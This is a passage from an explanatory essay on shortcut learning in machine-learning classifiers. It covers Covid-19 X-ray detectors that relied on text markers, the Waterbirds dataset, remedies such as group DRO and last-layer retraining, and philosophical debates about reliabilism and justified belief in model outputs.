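In dataset I, any systematic difference between the two sources also separates the sick from the healthy. An arrow that a journal author drew on a figure predicts Covid-19 perfectly, and so does the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. Some standard remedies train a network to ignore the source of an image. They can't work here, because a network that ignored everything correlated with the source would also ignore the disease.

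The team used DenseNet-121, a design shared by several of the published detectors. They first trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then replaced its last layer with 15 outputs, one for Covid-19 and one for each of the 14 conditions recorded in ChestX-ray14, and trained the whole network on the X-rays for 30 passes. They kept each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, which prevents a network from scoring well by recognising patients. A network can still score well by recognising sources, because the test images contain the same arrows and letters as the training images. The test set also had few positive images, since a tenth of GitHub-COVID is only about 40 X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team trained and audited hundreds of networks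 because chance events in training can produce different networks from the same procedure.

### Half the performance lost at new hospitals

The networks trained on dataset I did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so "half" presumably refers to the margin above 0.5, as in a fall from 0.98 to 0.74. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, reported that accuracy fell by half, but it can't have meant that the share of correct answers halved.

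AUROC measures how often the network scores a sick patient above a healthy one, so a different proportion of sick patients in Spain would not lower it. The problem therefore differs from the one in the clinic, where only the starting odds had changed. Here the features that the network used had become less informative.

The team tested two other explanations for the gap. One was that complex networks are especially prone to learning accidental patterns, but an older, simpler network and a logistic regression on 1,024 image features showed the same gap. The other was that the two datasets define the disease differently. An X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows obvious signs of Covid-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted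 evidence of the disease in it.

Networks trained on the Spanish dataset did no better when tested on dataset I. The Spanish images all came from the same region, but differences between the sources remained. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

Later work supports the general finding. In 2024, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested published detectors on data from several hospitals. The results contradicted many of the original reports, which had often claimed an AUROC above 0.90. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined the datasets themselves, using networks that respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a classifier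 trained on those images could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists put together, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

### Text markers and shoulders

A drop in performance doesn't show which features a network relied on. DeGrave and colleagues looked for them in three ways, beginning with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel i of an X-ray x the score

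$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here f is the network's output and x′ is a comparison image drawn from D, the Covid-negative training images. The program blends x′ with the X-ray being explained in a random proportion α and computes how strongly the output responds to pixel i in the blend. It multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages over many blends. Suppose a network computed 3 × (brightness of a marker pixel) + 0.5 × (brightness of a lung pixel). If the marker pixel has brightness 1.0 and averages 0.2 in the negative images, it scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the lung pixel has brightness 0.8 and averages 0.6, it scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The marker then accounts for almost all of the difference in output between this X-ray and a typical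 negative image.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for Covid-19.

For the second method, the team trained a pair of networks, one to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and the other to do the reverse. To keep the altered images realistic, the team trained other networks to tell them from real ones. The training also penalised the pair if converting an image and then converting it back didn't restore the original. The alterations showed how the two groups of X-rays differed. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but letters also appeared or vanished and the borders changed brightness. The detectors reliably put the altered images in the opposite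 class from the originals. This shows that the alterations included most of what the detectors used, but the lungs and letters changed together, so it can't separate their effects.

The third method separates them. The team swapped only the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of Covid-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. The team also moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up into the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700.

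These edits are good evidence that the classifier's output depends on the edited feature, because they change that feature and hold the rest fixed. But the published figures describe individual images, so they don't show how often a different letter would have changed a patient's diagnosis. A probability that starts low enough can still be low after a millionfold increase.

### Accuracy at new hospitals as a test of support

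In the training data, the style of the letter is conclusive evidence of Covid-19. In a hospital that puts the same style of letter on every X-ray, the letter is equally common among the sick and the healthy, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that a patient has Covid-19. An output that depends on the letter is therefore strongly supported in the training population but unsupported at that hospital. Testing on held-out images measures support only in the population that supplied the training data, so a large drop in performance at new hospitals shows that much of the support was specific to that population.

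A detector whose performance doesn't drop at new hospitals may still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks to recognise a patient's sex and others to recognise whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Both kinds also worked well on images from other hospitals. If more men than women had Covid-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut at both. The team concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease, since half of it disappeared at new hospitals and part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that still worked there. They did not measure the size of that part.

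DeGrave gives a harder example in the Allen School's account. A network might recognise from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and infer that Covid-19 is more likely. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se", and if the disease is more common among the old, the output is grounded. It can still mislead a doctor who already knows the patient's age. Suppose she puts the odds of Covid-19 at 1 to 4 for a patient of this age. If the network's output reflects only age but she treats it as new evidence that triples the odds, she will count age twice and raise her estimate from 20% to about 43%.

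### Shortcuts in medical imaging since 2025

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists more features of this kind: surgical ink on photographs of skin, chest drains on X-rays, and cues that people can't see but from which networks can infer sex, age or race. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain is excellent evidence that the patient has had the condition, but it is useless for finding patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) examines how a network's classifications change when the frame around the X-ray changes, and tries to reduce the effect by training the network to focus on the relevant region.

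Many current models learn to recognise several conditions at once from radiologists' reports. *RoentMod* (2025) proposes that these models also learn a shortcut, using one condition as a stand-in for another that often accompanies it. The paper's tool adds a single abnormality to a real X-ray, so a tester can see whether the scores for other conditions change too. The results indicate that leading models may take such shortcuts. These shortcuts can arise without any difference between hospitals, so collecting images from more hospitals wouldn't necessarily remove them.

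Finding information inside a network about which hospital an image came from does not show that the diagnosis depends on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. The review describes an experiment with UNI, a large model for images of tissue samples, in which Zhang added a step to suppress information about the hospital. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUROC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the diagnostic performance did not depend on that information. The review also warns that suppression can remove something useful, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their scanners.

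Saliency maps are also trusted less than they were. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review, says that they don't prove what caused an output and recommends tests that alter the image. By that standard, the swapped letters are the strongest evidence in the 2020 study.

### Durán's indicators of reliability

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models until someone has examined them with explanation methods. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán denies that justification requires showing how a model works inside. Under his computational reliabilism, it is enough that the algorithm is reliable, and we can recognise this from three families of indicators outside its inner workings.

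The first family is technical robustness, which includes checking outputs against independent data and a record of success with similar methods. The second is scientific practice, which covers the expertise of the people who built the model and how well its outputs fit established knowledge. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Researchers could compare the proposal with what they knew about how the virus enters cells. He contrasts this with "just a bunch of data analysis", where people take a model's output at face value. The third family is debate among scientists. After BenevolentAI's proposal, critics warned that the drug could leave some patients open to other infections, and the exchange helped settle how much evidence the proposal needed.

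Durán illustrates the need for the third family with a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. But doctors read the score as the risk if every patient received the same care, while the data reflected the different care that patients with asthma had received. If doctors had used the score to decide who needed a hospital bed, they could have withheld the care that had kept the risk low.

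The indicators come in degrees, and none guarantees reliability. A model may also be reliable in only one place. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Its advice matched that of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark far less often than its success in the United States had suggested.

The Covid-19 detectors show both the strength and the weakness of Durán's account. Testing on Spanish images is a form of validation, and it exposed the problem without anyone examining the network's internals. Swapping the letters also requires only inputs and outputs, so Durán can count it among his indicators. The saliency maps required access to the network's gradients, but they mainly suggested which features to swap. The weakness is that several indicators were favourable before the audit. The design had a good record, the networks passed their tests, and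 journals published the results. Durán says he doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting indicators, so his account gives little guidance to a doctor who had to decide in the spring of 2020 whether the favourable ones were enough.

### Smart and colleagues on moral justification

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify believing an output. They borrow an example from Feldman in which a novice and an expert both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert can't describe the mental process behind her belief, but only her belief is justified, because her process is reliable and the novice's guess is not. A well-tested bird classifier is like the expert, so believing its output can be justified even though the classifier is opaque.

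Smart and colleagues argue that acting on an output can require more than accuracy. When a decision seriously affects someone, that person should be able to contest it, new information should be able to overturn it, and somebody should have to answer for it. A prisoner whose risk score lengthens his time in jail can't explain his circumstances to the program that produced the score, and making the program more accurate would not change this. They therefore want to surround the model with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

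If a Covid-19 detector sends a patient to an isolation ward, the wrapper might consist of a laboratory test and a named doctor who can reverse the decision. This would protect her even if the detector were poor, and she would be entitled to it however good the detector was. So the objection is about what hospitals owe to the people they make decisions about, which is a separate question from whether reliabilism about belief is true. The two questions are still connected, since a patient can hardly contest a verdict if nobody can tell her that it rested on the letter in the corner of her X-ray.

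### Vandenburgh's argument from safety

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability isn't a good enough reason even for belief, at least for the kind of belief that ends an inquiry. He imagines a version of the detector that is accurate where the hospital uses it, although it relies partly on how the patient stood. A doctor who accepts its result has a justified belief that is probably true, but he argues that she still doesn't know that the patient has Covid-19.

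Vandenburgh first compares her to the person who read the right time from a stopped clock. But reading clocks is a good method, and that person was unlucky that his clock had stopped, whereas the detector's method depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer parallel in belief based on statistics alone.

His example is the Blue Bus case, a lawsuit over a bus crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. Someone who blamed that company after every such crash would be right about 80% of the time, so reliabilism seems to support the belief that its bus was involved. But the company's share has no connection with this particular crash, and would have been the same if another company's bus had been involved. Training can produce classifiers with the same defect, because it rewards accuracy whether or not a feature has any causal connection with the disease.

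The doctor's belief lacks safety because it could easily have been wrong. Suppose the detector correctly flags a patient with Covid-19. If it would also flag someone with healthy lungs standing in the same position, the first result was correct but unsafe. Vandenburgh holds that we should believe a model without further inquiry only if we can know that its outputs are correct, so he concludes that the doctor shouldn't trust this detector.

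Using the right part of the image doesn't guarantee safety either. Vandenburgh describes a detector that distinguishes Covid-19 from healthy lungs but also classifies SARS, a related disease, as Covid-19. Its positive results are safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even the correct ones are unsafe.

The comparison with the buses is weaker than it first appears. The letter on an X-ray is a fact about that patient's image, and the illness can be part of what caused it, whereas the company's market share has nothing to do with the individual crash. If a hospital sends patients with suspected Covid-19 to a separate machine, that machine's letter indicates that a doctor suspected the illness. That suspicion is evidence about the individual patient, much like testimony. The Blue Bus case is a better match for a program that ignores the X-ray and returns the most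 common diagnosis.

### What would decide between them

Vandenburgh attributes to Mishra the reliabilist reply that odd features matter only to the extent that they make a model less accurate in use. The detectors of 2020 can't settle the dispute, because they lost so much accuracy at new hospitals that both sides would reject them. The two sides would disagree about a model that relies on a shortcut but is still accurate at the hospital that uses it.

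In this invented example, a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have Covid-19. It uses a separate machine for 190 of these 200 and for 40 of the other 800. One detector returns "Covid" whenever the image comes from that machine. Another uses the appearance of the lungs and correctly classifies 90% of patients in every group. Later the hospital starts sending half of the 800 patients without Covid-19 to the separate machine.

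| | Follows the machine | Examines the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 95% | 90% |
| "Covid" verdicts that are wrong | 17% | 31% |
| Correct verdicts where machine and illness disagree | 0% | 90% |
| Correct verdicts after the change of routine | 59% | 90% |

Before the change, simple reliabilism favours the detector that follows the machine. Safety gives a less clear answer than Vandenburgh's argument suggests, because it depends on which cases count as close. If we keep the machine fixed and imagine healthy lungs, the detector that follows the machine is always wrong. But for the SARS example, Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as close when it is probable enough given the model's verdict. By that standard, a "Covid" verdict is less safe when it comes from the detector that examines the lungs, because 31% of those verdicts are wrong.

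For an actual model, more evidence would narrow the disagreement. Testers can alter the suspected feature in thousands of images and count how many verdicts change, which would go well beyond the single pairs that DeGrave and colleagues reported. They can also measure accuracy separately for patients who have the disease but whose images lack the feature, and for patients with the reverse. Tests at hospitals with different machines and routines would show how widely the shortcut works, and a hospital's records would show how often its routines change. If few verdicts change and the model remains accurate for those patients, both sides can accept it. If the shortcut is likely to break, a reliabilist also has reason to reject the model, because it has to be reliable for future patients too.

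In the remaining case, the shortcut is strong and stable. A reliabilist can point out that the detector that follows the machine makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients, while the one that examines the lungs makes 100. But those 50 mistakes include missing all ten patients with Covid-19 whom the hospital sent to the ordinary machine, presumably because no doctor suspected the disease. The other detector would find about nine of them. A hospital that bought a detector to catch cases its doctors overlook should therefore measure reliability on those patients, and by that measure a reliabilist would also choose the detector that examines the lungs.

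## Bird classifiers that rely on the background

The link between Covid-19 and the letters on the X-rays was accidental, and its strength at any given hospital was unknown. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a misleading link into a dataset on purpose, so they knew its exact strength. They made the dataset, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to decide whether each picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

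| Training pictures | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half are on land. The team measured accuracy separately for the four groups in the table. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four figures. Average accuracy is the mean of the four, weighted by each group's share of the training set, so it estimates how well the network would do on new pictures with the same mix of groups. A network trained in the standard way classified nearly every training picture correctly. On the test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

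Average accuracy hides the failure because the smallest group has little effect on it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a network that misclassified all of them could still average almost 99%. A program that ignored the bird and only checked for water would average 95%. Worst-group accuracy is a better guide to performance elsewhere, because accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of their accuracies and can't fall below the lowest.

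### Whether the background is evidence

In the training set, a water background appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 19. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training pictures but 85% of those with a water background. In the test set, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so it doesn't change the odds.

A lake in the background is therefore evidence for "waterbird" in the training population but not in the test population. Whether the background is evidence depends on the population, just as a model's reliability does. Ordinary photographs are a third population. Ducks spend time on water, so a lake behind a bird in these photographs is decent evidence that the bird is a duck. Sagawa and colleagues exaggerated this real pattern in the training set and then removed it from the test set.

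A network that made perfect use of the training data would still make mistakes on the test set when the bird was hard to make out. Suppose a picture shows a blurred bird on a lake, with a shape four times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. In the training mix, the odds of "waterbird" given a water background are 1,057 to 184. The shape divides those odds by four, leaving a probability of about 59%, so "waterbird" is the right answer there. If the background carries no information and waterbirds still make up 23% of the pictures, the probability is 7%.

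Real networks seem to combine the two sources in much this way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a trained network's scores for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. These scores are on a logarithmic scale, where adding corresponds to multiplying odds. A strong enough background can therefore outweigh the bird, even when the network classifies the bird correctly on its own. The finding doesn't show that the network gives each source the right weight, even for the mix of pictures it was trained on.

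### Few counterexamples and a preference for simple features

Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. A network that uses the background gets the other 95% right, so it is mainly those 240 pictures that can train it to use the bird instead. Results from Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training goes roughly this way. After one pass through the data, a standard network averaged 93.8% accuracy on the test pictures but only 6.7% on the worst group. A program that checked only for water would score about the same. After 300 passes, the network also got the exceptions in the training set right, but it scored only 60.0% on the worst group in the test set, which shows that it had partly memorised those exceptions.

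Both the shortage of exceptions and the surplus of matching pictures do harm. One method that Kirichenko and colleagues used for comparison throws away pictures until all four groups are the same size. The smallest group has 56 pictures, leaving at most 224 of the 4,795, yet worst-group accuracy rises to 89.1%.

The other explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on whichever predictive feature is easier to learn. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in 2020 with pictures whose top half might show a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half might show a car or a truck. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks used only the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 0% worst-group accuracy on test pictures whose halves disagreed. Telling water from forest is presumably easier than telling a grebe from a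 crow, since colour alone helps a lot. However, the Waterbirds results don't separate the effect of simplicity bias from that of the shortage of exceptions.

### Justification relative to an inductive bias

When the digit and the vehicle both predict the label perfectly, the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. The network's preference for the digit must come from its design and the way people train it. This preference is called an inductive bias, and every learner needs one. The "no-free-lunch" theorems of the 1990s formalize this by showing that every learning algorithm does badly in some situations where another does well, so none works best everywhere. Some people conclude that no learning algorithm is justified.

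Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, resists that conclusion with an argument he first developed with Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Many standard algorithms are general procedures that need two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. The set expresses the bias. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. If the set H is simple enough, a theorem guarantees that with enough data this procedure will very probably pick a rule almost as good as the best one in H. The error L of the chosen rule ĥ on new cases then has two parts:

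$$L(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} L(h)}_{\text{error of the best rule in } H} + \underbrace{L(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} L(h)}_{\text{error from picking a worse one}}$$

Suppose the set contains only two rules, "water means waterbird" and "water means landbird". On the Waterbirds training mix, the first rule is wrong 5% of the time. Minimising mistakes will almost certainly select it, so the second part of the error is zero, but the first part stays at 5% however much data arrives. *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*, a set of lecture slides by Sterkenburg (2023), contrasts this procedure with one that maximises mistakes, which here would pick the rule that is wrong 95% of the time. Given this set, minimising is plainly the better procedure, whether or not the set is a good one. Sterkenburg calls this justification model-relative, where "model" means the set of candidates,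 and he denies that any choice of set has an absolute justification.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training sample. The balanced test pictures don't, so the fact that both rules are wrong on half of them doesn't refute the theorem. Sterkenburg treats such a change of population as a question about the theory's scope. The guarantee also concerns the procedure before anyone has drawn a sample. Strictly, all we can infer from it about the rule that was picked is that a reliable method picked it. A reliabilist may be content with that, since a belief gets the same kind of credential from a reliable process.

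This kind of justification can seem too easy to get. Someone who considers only silly rules can choose the best of them and claim to be justified relative to those rules. Sterkenburg gives the pragmatic answer that inquiry always starts from beliefs nobody at the time seriously doubts, and that the useful question is how to improve on them. He adds that it is better to build in biases that agree with what we believe about the subject. By that standard, the builders of a bird classifier that relies on the background are at fault, because they know that people sort birds by species, not by background.

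They may not be able to act on this knowledge, though. A deep network's bias comes from its architecture and the details of its training rather than from an explicit list of rules, and developers adjust both the architecture and the training largely by trial and error. Sterkenburg concedes that classical theory has trouble explaining why such networks do well on new data. Still, a network does well only where its bias suits the data. Its classification of a waterbird in a forest may be justified relative to the assumption that new pictures will have the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training pictures, but most people who want to identify a bird don't make that assumption.

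### What a network represents and what its output uses

A network that misclassifies a gull among trees may not have learned what gulls look like, or it may have learned this but relied more on the trees. To tell these cases apart, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with stronger or weaker links between bird and background. They tested each network on the usual pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

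| Training pictures | Worst group, usual test pictures | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, the networks trained with misleading backgrounds recognised birds almost as well as the others. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background got about 94%. The network in the last row couldn't have learned any link between birds and scenery during this training, yet it did barely better on the usual pictures than the one trained with 95% matching. Unfamiliar clutter behind a bird seems to lower a network's accuracy too, so a low worst-group score doesn't prove that the network has learned a spurious correlation.

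The team's remedy, deep feature reweighting, follows from the grey pictures. The earlier layers of an image network turn the picture into a list of numbers, its representation. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The procedure is:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take held-out pictures in which the four groups are equally common, and train a new last layer on them.

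A made-up example shows why this can work. Let w be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let s be +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's. The old last layer computes 2w + 1.5s and outputs "waterbird" if the total is positive. A landbird on a lake gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the output is wrong. On a grey background, w is 0, so the total is −1.5 and the output is right. If retraining changes the formula to 0.2w + 2s, the landbird on the lake gets −1.8, which is also right. The network still computes w and s from the picture in the same way, and only their weights in the last layer have changed.

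On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy on the training mix from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected, because the background is evidence in that mix and the new layer largely stops using it. The team also reduced a network's reliance on backgrounds in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and attributed a small loss of accuracy there to the backgrounds being informative.

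These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so some of their knowledge of birds may have come from there, which affects how much the result shows about learning. But small networks without this earlier training gave similar results on most of the domino pictures. A new last layer could usually recover the harder half, even when the original network had not used it. The exception was pictures that paired digits with cars and trucks, where the harder feature was difficult to recover if the digit had predicted the label perfectly.

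### Whether the output was based on the bird

It is tempting to compare the original network to Alfred, who had good evidence for his belief but didn't use it. The network represented the bird and answered from the scenery. The comparison is too harsh for the network trained with 95% matching. On McCain's account, a reason for a belief must be enough to sustain it when the other direct causes are gone. Grey backgrounds come close to removing the other cause, and the bird alone then sustained the right answer about 94% of the time. (Grey may not be perfectly neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blank top half on a domino looks more like a 1 than a 0.)

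With a contrary background, however, the network was wrong on about a quarter of the worst group. So for many pictures of gulls at sea, the output was based on the bird in McCain's sense but was still unsafe, because putting the same gull over a forest would have changed it. The network trained only on matching backgrounds is closer to Alfred. It could recognise the bird on grey as well as any other network, but with a contrary background it was wrong on more than 60% of the worst group.

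Retraining the last layer therefore changes what an output is based on without changing the available evidence. If the new layer succeeds, this shows that information about the bird was available, but not that the old output used it, because a new last layer makes a new classifier. The tests with grey and contrary backgrounds show how far the original output depended on the bird, because they change the picture and leave the network as it was.

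### Group-robust training

The main rival remedy changes training from the start. Sagawa and colleagues took it over from earlier work and made it effective for large neural networks. Standard training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

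Here θ is the network's weights, g is a group, P_g is the distribution of pictures in that group, and ℓ is the loss on one picture. In practice, the program keeps a number for each group. Whenever it draws a picture, it raises the number for that picture's group, by more if the loss is large, and rescales all four numbers to sum to one. It then adjusts θ in proportion to that group's number, so groups with high losses come to have the most influence on training.

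With ordinary training settings, group DRO largely failed. A large network can fit every training picture, and once the loss is near zero in all the groups, there is no worst group left to improve. Worst-group accuracy reached only 76.9% on Waterbirds and didn't improve at all on a dataset of celebrity faces. The team then stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, for instance by penalising large weights. With the penalty, standard training scored 21.3% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 84.6%. Because training loss is a poorer guide to performance on new pictures for small groups, the team also added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant. The amount added for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds in forests. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

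Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the two remedies on tasks that don't involve birds. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to say how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction".

| Worst-group accuracy (average in brackets) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
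|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Retrained last layer | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |

Neither method is always better. Retraining the last layer takes far less computation and needs group labels only for a small held-out set, whereas group DRO needs them for all the training data. But retraining the last layer is limited by what the network has already learned. Ordinary ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by surface texture, and when texture and shape conflicted, one such network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on images without their normal textures reached 81.4%.

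Both remedies require someone to know which feature to suspect, though the suspicion needn't be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the program "wearing lipstick" instead of sex, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. But people still had to suspect something related to the right feature, and no one would have sorted chest X-rays by the style of a letter before an audit drew attention to it.

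Later work has tried to remove this requirement. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Qiu and others that retrains the last layer with extra weight on held-out examples on which the network does poorly. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also seeks robustness without group labels. The trade-off between average and worst-case performance was still a concern in 2026, when *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* called for benchmarks that measure competing goals together and report how much improving one worsens the others. The figures in the table come from image networks and a small language model of an older generation, so they are weak evidence of how well either remedy would work on the large models now in use.

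### The Justification Deficit

Worst-group accuracy shows that something is wrong but not which outputs depend on the background. To address this, *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes the Justification Deficit, which measures how far a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. The paper presents it as a way to evaluate models, not as a new training goal. The abstract reports that high accuracy didn't guarantee a low deficit on two benchmarks with known causal structure, but it gives no formula or numerical results.

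Such a measure would be easy to build for Waterbirds. One could take every picture that a network classifies with at least 90% confidence, swap the background while keeping the bird, and count how many classifications change. If 200 out of 1,000 changed, the deficit would be 20%. It makes sense to count only confident classifications, because a 55% probability of "waterbird" based on a lake is only a weak claim.

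The paper claims more broadly that a model can predict successfully without meeting the standards for justified belief. Critics of simple reliabilism agree on this. The step from "causally irrelevant" to "unable to justify" is doubtful, and it depends on what counts as irrelevant.

A feature can be relevant to a prediction without causing the thing predicted. A rash is evidence of measles because measles causes it. The sign on the X-ray in the clinic was also an effect of the disease, and it still multiplied the odds of disease by nine. A feature and the thing predicted can also share a cause. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so a sailor who sees the barometer fall has good reason to reef his sails. Requiring features to be causes would be far too strict, since it would rule out even the ideal bird classifier, which recognizes a puffin by its beak although the beak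 doesn't cause the bird to be a puffin.

A more lenient standard would require only some causal connection, in either direction or through a common cause. The rash and the barometer would meet it, but so would the background. Sagawa and colleagues chose the scenery according to the kind of bird, so in the training set the background is an effect of the bird's kind, just as the rash is an effect of measles. The difference is that the connection between measles and rashes persists in other towns, whereas the researchers applied their 95% rule only to the training set.

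This suggests a better defence of the causal standard. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* recommends that developers consider interventional accuracy, meaning accuracy after somebody has changed something, as well as accuracy on data as they find it. Knowing the mechanism behind a correlation often lets us predict which changes will break it before anyone has tested the model in the new place. The mechanism also matters when people change the feature itself. For example, covering a rash with make-up would lead to a wrong diagnosis without curing the patient. But a causal relationship can still vary in strength, since a symptom may be rarer in vaccinated patients, and a correlation that nobody can explain may hold for decades.

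*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* describes reliabilists as preferring to look at the model's record of tracking the phenomenon. But a record covers only the populations in which someone has kept one. A network that relied on the background would have an excellent record on pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, and its outputs there would even be grounded. A high Justification Deficit would give a buyer reason to ask whether her own pictures have that mix. She couldn't use it to find out, because it measures how much the network depends on the background, not how much support the background gives the outputs on her pictures.

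## Wrong labels: random labels, faulty test sets and a health score trained on cost

In Waterbirds, the scenery misled the networks, but the labels gave the right kind of bird. The labels in many other datasets are less reliable. Training treats every label as correct, and testers usually score the model against labels from the same source, so wrong labels can corrupt both what a model learns and the evidence that it works.

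### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues studied the extreme case of labels unrelated to the inputs. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. They gave each of the 50,000 training pictures a random label, then trained networks with the same design and settings as for the true labels. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorize them. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

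| | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

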